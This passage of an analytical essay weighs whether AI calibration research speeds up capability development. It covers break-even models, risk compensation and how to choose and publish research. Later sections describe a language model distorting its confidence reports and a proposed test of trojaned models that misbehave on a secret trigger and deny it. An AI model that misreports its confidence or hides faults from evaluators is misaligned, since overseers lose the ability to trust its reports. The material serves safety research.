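More importantly, the result is a percentage of the value of the safety work, so it doesn't apply to work that has no value. The commenter thought most critics had such work in mind, since they usually doubt that the supposed safety progress makes anyone safer. Work like that would be a poor use of time even without side effects. For calibration research, then, what matters most is p, the chance that the method works on near-prepotent systems.

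*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* is directed mainly at people who advance capabilities on purpose and justify it as a help to alignment, and less at incidental progress from safety research, according to a clarification in its comments. Most calibration research belongs in the second category, so the post's demand for overwhelming evidence applies to it less directly.

### Whether a small advance grows over time

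The same post argued that small advances are more dangerous than they look because progress compounds. Its graph showed capability growing exponentially, with a second curve that started slightly higher and reached a lethal level years earlier.

Shah objected that the supposedly small advance in the graph equaled a third or a half of the time left before catastrophe. He argued that compounding doesn't increase the time gained on an exponential curve. If capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 5%, every later milestone arrives about 26 days sooner, whether it is one year away or ten.

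The post answers that an extra $2 billion of investment growing by 20% a year becomes far more than $2 billion after ten years. This is true, as it would grow to about $12.4 billion. But if total investment started at $200 billion and grew at the same rate, the extra money would still be 1% of the total after ten years, and investment would still be only about 20 days ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

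If the speed of progress depends only on how far the field has come, research that moves the field forward by half a month makes every later point arrive half a month sooner. This holds even if progress follows a hyperbolic curve, which grows faster than an exponential, though one commenter suspected that compounding might matter more in that case. The half-month lead can grow or shrink only if the speed of progress also depends on something else.

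One such factor, according to the post, is that more impressive models attract more money and people, which would increase the lead. In a reply that is evidently his, Christiano defended his argument by pointing to factors that would reduce it. Chips still have to improve, investors have to scale up their spending, and people have to learn the field. More impressive AI can only partly speed up these processes, because they take time of their own. He found it "very plausible" that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year.

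Half of the lost time would then return later. Christiano also thinks later time is worth more, because safety research becomes more useful when people can study systems that are close to dangerous. If a later year is worth twice as much as a present one, gaining half a year later would make up for losing a year now.

He thought faster progress had probably become harmful around the time of GPT-3, though less harmful than people would guess if they ignored the returned time. The post's writers agreed that it had become harmful but put the turning point nearer to GPT-2.

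A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies technological progress, said that the group's early, unpublished work on past trends had found no sign that a large advance slowed later progress. This suggests that time lost to faster development may not be regained. The data were limited and the group had not done rigorous statistics, so this is only weak evidence against Christiano's claim.

If Christiano is right and the two effects cancel exactly, the speed term in the break-even model disappears. A method with no risk of false security would then be worth developing at any chance of success. But if misplaced trust added 1 point of risk, the method would still need a 33% chance of working.

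### Safer methods and riskier releases

Developers may respond to a safety method by taking risks they would otherwise avoid. This is called risk compensation, and it can happen even when the method works and nobody is misled about its limits.

The interactive tool *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models the tradeoff between safety and performance for companies competing to build AI. In the model, a company can build a more capable system if it accepts a higher risk of disaster. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at every level of performance, and the company then decides how much of this improvement to keep as safety and how much to use to increase performance.

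For example, suppose a company accepts a 2% risk of disaster, and every 10 points of performance add 1 percentage point of risk. It will build a system with a performance of 20. After a breakthrough, it takes 15 points to add the same risk. The original system would now carry a risk of about 1.3%, but a company that still accepts 2% will build one with a performance of 30.

Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool with Trager, notes that risk compensation usually removes only part of the benefit of a safety device, as with seatbelts and bicycle helmets. Competition removes more of it, because a company that keeps the extra safety may lose to one that trades it for performance. In some versions of the model, the whole benefit disappears. A breakthrough could also increase the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that the group considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

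The outcome is different if companies are already close to the highest performance they can practically reach. If nobody in the example could build a system with performance above 24, the company would stop there and its risk would fall to 1.6%. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care least about safety, because those companies already build the most capable systems they can. The model assumes that the breakthrough doesn't raise this limit, but calibration research might raise it if it sped up development.

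Calibrated reports could encourage risk compensation. A cautious developer willing to accept a 2% risk might stop at an estimated 1% because it doesn't trust its estimates. With a well-calibrated report, it could go up to 2%. An overconfident developer might believe its risk was 1% when it was 5%, and the same report would give it a reason to stop. Whether better calibration makes releases safer depends on which kind of developer is more common.

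Risk compensation reduces b in the break-even model. If developers took enough extra risk to cancel half of the safety they gained, b would fall from 2 points to 1, and the break-even probability would be 10% without false security and 55% with it. If the extra risk cancelled all of the safety gained, the research would not break even at any probability of success.

David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, describes a related danger in a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Companies have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes valuable before it becomes trustworthy, which gives companies a huge incentive to deploy it. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger". A calibration method that works on ordinary tasks but not on safety verdicts could bring a system to this stage.

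Other models give more encouraging results. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a reasonable developer in a hurry and concludes that capability research can make it willing to give up more usefulness for safety. If each further gain in usefulness is worth less than the last, a developer with a very useful system loses less by giving up some of that usefulness.

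These results are sensitive to their assumptions. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably improve safety unless those developers care much more about it than their competitors do. *Information in risky technology races* cautions against relying too heavily on any single model, including its own. The racing models show that a better safety method doesn't necessarily lead to safer releases, but we can't use them to estimate how much of the safety benefit real companies would keep.

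### Critch's later view

ARCHES had said that transparency and calibration *might* speed up AI development. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) extends the warning to the whole field, writing that advances in safety and alignment "almost always" do. Companies quickly use any method that makes AI do what people want, to release products sooner and to build better tools for their own engineers.

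Critch also gives up the assumption that slower development is always safer. If powerful AI arrived only after computing power had become extremely abundant, it might be able to exploit that abundance all at once, so an earlier arrival could be less dangerous. He concludes that nobody can judge a technical advance without a "social model", meaning an account of who will receive the idea and what they will do with it. A few months of acceleration might matter little or a great deal, depending on how careful the first developers to use a method are.

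Several replies to *Safety isn't safety without a social model* accepted its main point but disputed how widely it applies. One argued that making AI obedient could still help on average, even if it speeds up development, if AI that nobody can direct is a much bigger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people. A researcher who believes this could reasonably work on obedience without tracing every possible use. Another compared Critch's myths to the statement that ball bearings are perfect spheres. That statement is false, but what matters is whether it is a good enough approximation.

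These objections weaken Critch's claim that every technical advance needs its own social analysis, but they are less persuasive for calibration. Calibration's value for safety comes almost entirely from how people act on the reports, so a researcher who leaves those people out cannot estimate f or b.

### When AI systems do the research

The 2023 estimates assumed that people did nearly all AI research. AI systems now do a growing share of it in the leading laboratories, which changes each part of the calculation.

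The number of researchers becomes a poor measure of A if a laboratory runs thousands of AI agents. The share of computing power it gives to safety work may then matter more than the share of its staff who do that work. This could make A larger or smaller.

B probably rises for calibration. An AI research agent that recognises when it is likely to be wrong needs less human checking and wastes fewer experiments, so better confidence would speed up every project the agent works on. Suppose it made the part of research that AI systems do 10% faster and left the rest unchanged:

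| Share of research time that AI systems account for | Time saved per year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 days |
| 50% | 17 days |
| 90% | 30 days |

These numbers are also invented, and safety researchers would benefit from the same agents. But the table shows how a method that hardly mattered in 2023 could later speed up AI development significantly, even if the method itself doesn't improve.

Krueger's talk suggests a stronger version of this effect, in which organisations take people out of decisions to move faster. An organisation may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI system could act on it almost immediately. Krueger expects the temptation to remove people to matter more than sudden jumps in computing power, which are the more familiar worry. The temptation would be harder to resist if a laboratory could use confidence reports to decide when to skip human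 review.

C has probably risen too. The commenter who proposed C expected it to rise as the rest of the world began preparing for AI, because a faster schedule would then prevent more useful work. If C were 100 instead of 10, side effects would offset between 10% and 100% of the value of safety research, even with B still at 10%.

The claim that slower progress later will make up for time lost now also looks weaker. It depends on slow processes, such as training people and building products, continuing to hold development back. AI systems that do the research themselves would remove some of those delays, and the remaining delays may have less time to matter. Christiano acknowledged this possibility in 2023, writing that current progress could be significantly harmful if catastrophically risky AI was very close.

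One change could raise p if safety research becomes more useful as systems approach dangerous abilities. Calibration researchers can now test their methods on models that show some signs of deception and evaluation awareness, which were hard to study in 2023. But three of the four assumptions behind the reassuring estimate have probably moved in the less reassuring direction, and the figure of 1% to 10% is not reliable enough for decisions in 2026.

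### Where calibration stands

Calibration research probably speeds up development less than work on making AI follow instructions. RLHF changed what a model does for every user, whereas temperature scaling changes only a number attached to its answers. Much of the commercial gain from confidence scores also comes from discrimination (telling right answers from wrong ones) rather than calibration. It is harder to say whether calibration research speeds up development more than transparency research does. Transparency research has contributed a component to a frontier-scale model, but calibration can save money in products that companies already sell.

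The risk of false security sets calibration apart more clearly. People may notice the badly behaved model that results when RLHF fails, whereas a calibration failure on a safety verdict produces a reassuring probability, which developers may use as their reason to release the model. The better calibration has performed on ordinary questions, the more they are likely to trust it. Deception detectors carry a similar risk, but they address the reason the reports might fail, so progress on them could also raise p for calibration.

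Some safety work seems less exposed to both problems. One reply to Critch singled out two kinds as overwhelmingly positive: demonstrations of how easily people can remove a model's safeguards, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Such work gives companies little to build into a product, and a worrying result gives nobody a reason to relax. A reassuring result could still mislead people, as the calculation with 300 tests showed.

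Calibration therefore has a worse balance of safety gained to faster development than most safety research when developers use it to approve the release of near-prepotent systems, and a much better one when they use it to decide which answers a person should check. The mathematics and training methods can be identical in both cases, but f differs because it depends on what people are willing to do based on a calibrated probability.

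## Choosing and publishing calibration research with the side effects in view

Researchers can begin by writing down how a project might do harm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a 15-question form for this. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently limit humanity's potential. Eight questions cover how the work could make advanced AI safer, six cover the balance between safety and general capability, and the last is for any other comments.

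In question 9, researchers explain how the work improves safety more than capability. In question 10, they argue against themselves by naming a way the work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks". Hendrycks and Mazeika call unintended gains in capability "capabilities externalities". In one of their sample answers, for a project on moral behaviour in text games, the researchers acknowledge that they modified a popular software library to make GPT-2 generate text faster. They considered the effect minor because other tools already gave similar speeds.

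A model can become more truthful by being more accurate, better calibrated or more honest. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer calibration to accuracy as a research goal because higher accuracy clearly makes a model more capable. But they also rate work on making a model's uncertainty calibrated and easy to interpret among the least neglected areas of safety, giving it one point out of three for neglectedness, while honesty gets three. One more calibration project may therefore add little to safety or to the speed of development.

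### Two completed forms

*Representation Engineering* (2023) describes how to read and steer a model's internal activity, for example towards honesty. It answers Question 9 by saying that the method only nudges the behaviour of a fixed underlying model, so capability does not improve "in any broad way". In answer to Question 10, it says that people may worry less about deceptive AI, which could encourage developers and countries to race. This answer treats false security seriously, but it doesn't identify any way the method could make a model more capable.

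Eighteen months later, other researchers tried to do exactly that. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, compared a model's activity on problems it had solved with its activity on failed problems or random letters. From the difference they calculated a control vector c, and added it to the activity x in a middle layer:

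x′ = x + αc

The number α sets the strength and direction of the push. Steering slightly improved small models on simple reasoning tasks without any further training. With Mistral-7B, a vector taken from logic puzzles raised accuracy on school mathematics almost exactly as much as one taken from the mathematics problems. The gains were modest and the models were old, so the method may not improve capability broadly. But steering can make a fixed model more capable, so we can't assume a method has no effect on capability just because it leaves the model fixed.

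Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) filled in the same form for *The Expertise Problem*, a study of RLHF with several teachers, each reliable only on some questions. In simulations with four artificial teachers, always asking the most expert one gave a walking robot an average final score of 890, compared with 259 for choosing a teacher at random. This shows the possible gain from choosing teachers well, but not how to achieve it, because real teachers' expertise isn't known in advance.

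Daniels-Koch and Freedman answer Question 10 much more directly. They said that better reward modelling, which means learning from people's judgements what to reward, had already improved language models, and that further progress could hasten existential risk. It could also let people with less expertise train AI systems for harmful purposes. They still expected a net benefit but said they were uncertain, and that the answer depends mostly on whether reward modelling as a whole does more good than harm.

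This form is more useful to a critic because it specifies a mechanism the critic can examine. Daniels-Koch and Freedman still published the paper and released their code.

### Whether self-assessment changes decisions

Both forms are appended to finished papers, too late to affect the choice of project. An earlier review may do more. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a Stanford scheme that withheld money from a major AI funding programme until researchers had discussed their proposal's risks to society with a panel. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These results are self-reported, and some of the changes may have been small.

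Researchers may also be poor judges of their work's side effects. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their work. Applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who engaged more with the wider effects had brought in specialists from other fields. A calibration project might benefit from consulting someone who sells AI products and can judge what a better confidence score would be worth.

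The quality of the answers varies widely. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) answers Question 10 by saying that the work speeds up AI development only in the way that any comprehensive model of society might. *HarmBench* (2024), which tests how well models refuse harmful requests, gives an answer that calibration researchers could almost copy. It says that automated tools for finding failures could make AI systems more reliable, and so strengthen the economic incentive to let them act on their own.

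*HarmBench* is the latest clear example of a paper with a completed form, though a few papers from 2025 or 2026 may also include one. The form did not become standard, even though the organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* offered $50,000 in prizes for good discussions of existential risk.

The NeurIPS conference still uses its broader checklist, whose examples of negative effects include disinformation, surveillance and unfair treatment, but not faster AI progress. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), the entry on societal effects only describes the paper as "a deep benchmark analysis" that uncovers trends. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that such checklists lead researchers to treat ethics as bureaucracy.

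There is little evidence that filling in a form changes what researchers do. It is more likely to do so if they complete the form before they start the project, show it to a sceptic and write down which answer would make them drop the project.

### Four design choices

**Papers should report calibration error separately from accuracy.** If this shows that a method improves only calibration, it weakens the speed-up claim. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on general capability alongside its effect on safety. A Brier score alone can't separate a gain in calibration from a gain in capability. Rescaling System A's confidence lowered its score from 0.25 to 0.21. Raising its accuracy from 70% to 75% while leaving its confidence at 90% would also give 0.21 (0.15² + 0.75 × 0.25), but that would be a gain in capability.

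Reporting calibration and accuracy separately takes little extra work, since both can be calculated from the same test answers. A method that leaves accuracy unchanged could still speed up AI development by making products easier to sell. Researchers should therefore also report discrimination (how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones) and any savings in computation or staff time.

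Calibration research is better aimed at safety verdicts and rare failures than at general question answering. Fewer products depend on those two, so the work is less likely to speed up AI development. It is also less likely to do net harm, because success would improve the decisions that matter most for safety.

Ordinary calibration error is a poor guide here. A system that reports 99.9% reliability and achieves 99% has a calibration error of only 0.009, yet it fails ten times as often as it reports. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe reliability in "nines":

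k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. On this scale the system reports three nines and achieves two, so the error is easy to see.

The main drawback is the amount of data needed. By the 3/n rule, confirming 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Companies also want to predict rare failures before they give AI agents more freedom, so the research is still likely to speed up AI development somewhat.

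**Researchers should test a method on models trained to deceive before claiming that it scales.** Such tests address the claim that calibration methods don't yet work on near-prepotent systems. *The Confidence Game* (2026) shows why tests on cooperative models aren't enough. It analyses a two-round game in which an AI system reports its confidence and a person decides whether to delegate to it. Honest reporting was not a stable strategy. A current language model distorted its reports in nearly every situation, always in the same direction, even when the researchers had set up the game so that the model was calibrated.

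The distortion destroyed most of delegation's potential benefit, largely because it removed information. Suppose a model reports 95% both when its internal estimate is 60% and when it is 90%. A user who knows this can discount the figure but can't tell which estimate produced it, and temperature scaling couldn't either.

If a method fails on deceptive models, researchers should not claim that it scales. Passing is weaker evidence that a method scales than failing is that it doesn't, as is also true for deception detectors. Researchers also have to pay to build deceptive models and keep them from causing harm.

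**Researchers can state the range of systems on which their method works.** This doesn't extend the method to more systems, but it reduces false security and so weakens the claim of net harm. The range should cover more than model size. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes, citing earlier work on language models, that the calibration of stated confidence depends on the wording of the request and on the model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) warns that findings from red teaming, the deliberate search for a system's faults, can go out of date when developers change the system.

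A useful statement might read: "Calibration error was 0.03 on 5,000 chemistry questions, with these three model versions and this prompt. We did not test models with a reason to misreport." This takes little effort to write, although it may make the paper look less impressive. A company can still quote the 0.03 without the rest.

### What to publish

Calibration researchers must decide whether to publish work that others could use to build more capable systems, a question that divided interpretability researchers in 2023. Publishing in full helps every developer move faster, but it also lets anyone check the work for mistakes. Secrecy makes little sense for a method as simple as temperature scaling, which an engineer could rediscover in an afternoon.

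A delayed release gives safety researchers a head start that lasts only until somebody else publishes the idea. If a company releases a similar method after two months, a six-month delay has gained two months at most. Outsiders can't check the method for faults during the delay, and developers who received it early may already be relying on it.

Sharing only with safety teams limits the speed-up further, but many of those teams work for the companies that build the most capable models. These companies could then use the method in their products while academics could not examine it. OpenAI's paper on red teaming describes a related problem, in which outside testers with early access to a system gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

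Secrecy also makes checking less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because flaws often escape red teams with limited access or resources. Suppose each team examining a calibration method has an independent 20% chance of finding a serious fault. Three safety teams together have a 49% chance of finding it, and twenty teams have a 99% chance. Restricting a method can therefore slow development slightly while greatly increasing the danger that people wrongly trust the method.

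The case for secrecy is stronger for safety tests than for methods. In their discussion of formal verification, Critch and Krueger argue that developers who have every test can fix the faults the tests detect and miss the others. Good results then lose much of their value as evidence, like the score of a classifier trained on its test questions. When the stakes are very high, Critch and Krueger want some criteria always kept from the designers and used only for the final decision on deployment.

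Calibration researchers could publish their method and scores while independent assessors keep some of the test cases private. This wouldn't reduce how much the method speeds up AI development, but it would make false reassurance less likely.

### Speeding up only what helps safety

Some safety researchers propose deliberately improving the skills that AI systems lack for safety research, so that the systems become good at it before they become dangerous in other ways. The usual example is reasoning about questions that have no answer key, as in philosophy. Calibration is a natural candidate too, since an AI system that knows when its research may be wrong needs less checking.

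Whether calibration research helps depends on how much it also speeds up AI development in general. Suppose safety researchers need 40 months to prepare and dangerous systems will arrive in 36. Calibration work that makes safety research 20% faster cuts the 40 months to 33.3, which is soon enough unless the same work also makes dangerous systems arrive more than about 2.7 months earlier.

| Speed-up of other AI development | Dangerous systems arrive after | Safety work finishes |
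|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0 months | 2.7 months before |
| 5% | 34.3 months | 1.0 month before |
| 10% | 32.7 months | 0.6 months after |

With these invented numbers, the plan fails if it speeds up other development by more than 8%, even though it helps safety research far more.

The main objection is that the same weaknesses hold back research on designing new AI and research on making it safe. AI systems that reason poorly about messy problems, or are unreliable when nobody can check the answer, are bad at both. Improvements also tend to spread. For example, the seemingly small trick of asking models to think step by step helped inspire today's reasoning models. And some preparations, such as negotiating a pause or building ways to verify one, take time that a better AI researcher can't supply.

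Supporters can reply that philosophy matters more to safety than to ordinary engineering, which is plausible, but they would have to show that training a model in philosophy doesn't also improve its reasoning about everything else. Even an AI that is very good at research would be of limited use for safety if people couldn't trust its results. Hendrycks and Mazeika think safety researchers don't need to advance general capabilities, because plenty of other people already do and safety researchers can use the results later.

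Calibration researchers who want to avoid speeding up AI development have reason to prefer work on whether a system reports its confidence honestly over work that makes its estimates more useful for every task. Work on honesty could still speed up development, because companies also want honest agents.

### A confidence score for customer service

A hypothetical project aims to reduce the computation needed to produce confidence scores for customer-service agents. The existing method has the agent answer each question ten times and measures how often the answers agree. The new method reads a score from a single answer, which saves about 90% of the computation. The agent answers only when the score is high enough and leaves the other cases to staff.

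The answer to Question 10 would be that the score lets companies run more agents with fewer people, and would probably work for programming and research agents too. The effect could be larger where people insist on a safeguard. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) describes AI agents that prescribe drugs and automatically pass a case to a clinician when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. Its survey measures how much calibrated escalation affects people's willingness to permit such agents, with answers ranging up to refusing permission without it. If many people would refuse, a cheap and reliable score could lead them to accept AI agents in whole professions.

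The speed-up claim therefore applies, though one project would probably have a small effect. At the break-even model's invented rate of 0.2 points of risk per lost month, a day's speed-up adds less than 0.01 points. But a score tested on refunds and late parcels has almost no chance of working as a safety verdict on a near-prepotent system, so the project offers almost no reduction in catastrophic risk to offset even that small increase. Fewer wrong answers to customers may well justify the project, but a company, rather than a safety fund, should pay for it.

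It would still be worthwhile to report calibration error separately and state the tested range. The researchers should also check whether an agent rewarded for closing cases without human help learns to overstate its confidence. Full release is the sensible choice, because companies would build similar scores anyway and outsiders could find where this one fails.

### A test of safety verdicts on deceptive models

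Now imagine a project to test whether safety verdicts stay calibrated when models try to hide their faults. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend studying "trojans", models that behave normally until they meet a secret trigger, as a small-scale version of a system that waits for its chance to misbehave. The test could work as follows:

1. One team builds 200 models. Half are safe, and half misbehave on a secret trigger and deny it when asked.
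2. A second team knows that half the models are unsafe but not which ones. It uses the method under test to give each model a probability of being safe.
3. The first team reveals the answers, and both teams calculate calibration error and discrimination.
4. They repeat the test with models that have the same faults but don't hide them. A difference in the results would suggest that concealment is to blame.

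Suppose the method gives 50 of the models a 90% chance of being safe. If it is calibrated, about 45 of them will be safe, with a standard error of about four percentage points. A true rate of 60% would be obvious, but the test couldn't reliably distinguish 85% from 90%. The test is therefore useful for ruling out methods that fail badly, but not for establishing that a method is good enough for an irreversible decision.

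This project offers companies little to sell, so it should speed up development less than the customer-service score would. It also directly tests the claim of limited reach. A bad result would be a useful warning to developers not to rely on the method. A good result is riskier, because a developer might present it as proof that the method works on any deceptive system. The researchers could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand to describe a good result only as "no large loss of calibration on these models".

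Researchers should publish the safety test's design, its scores and a sample of its models, and leave the remaining models and triggers with independent assessors. Developers who had all of them could adjust their methods until the methods passed. The test therefore needs more secrecy than the commercial product, even though the test is less likely to speed up AI development.
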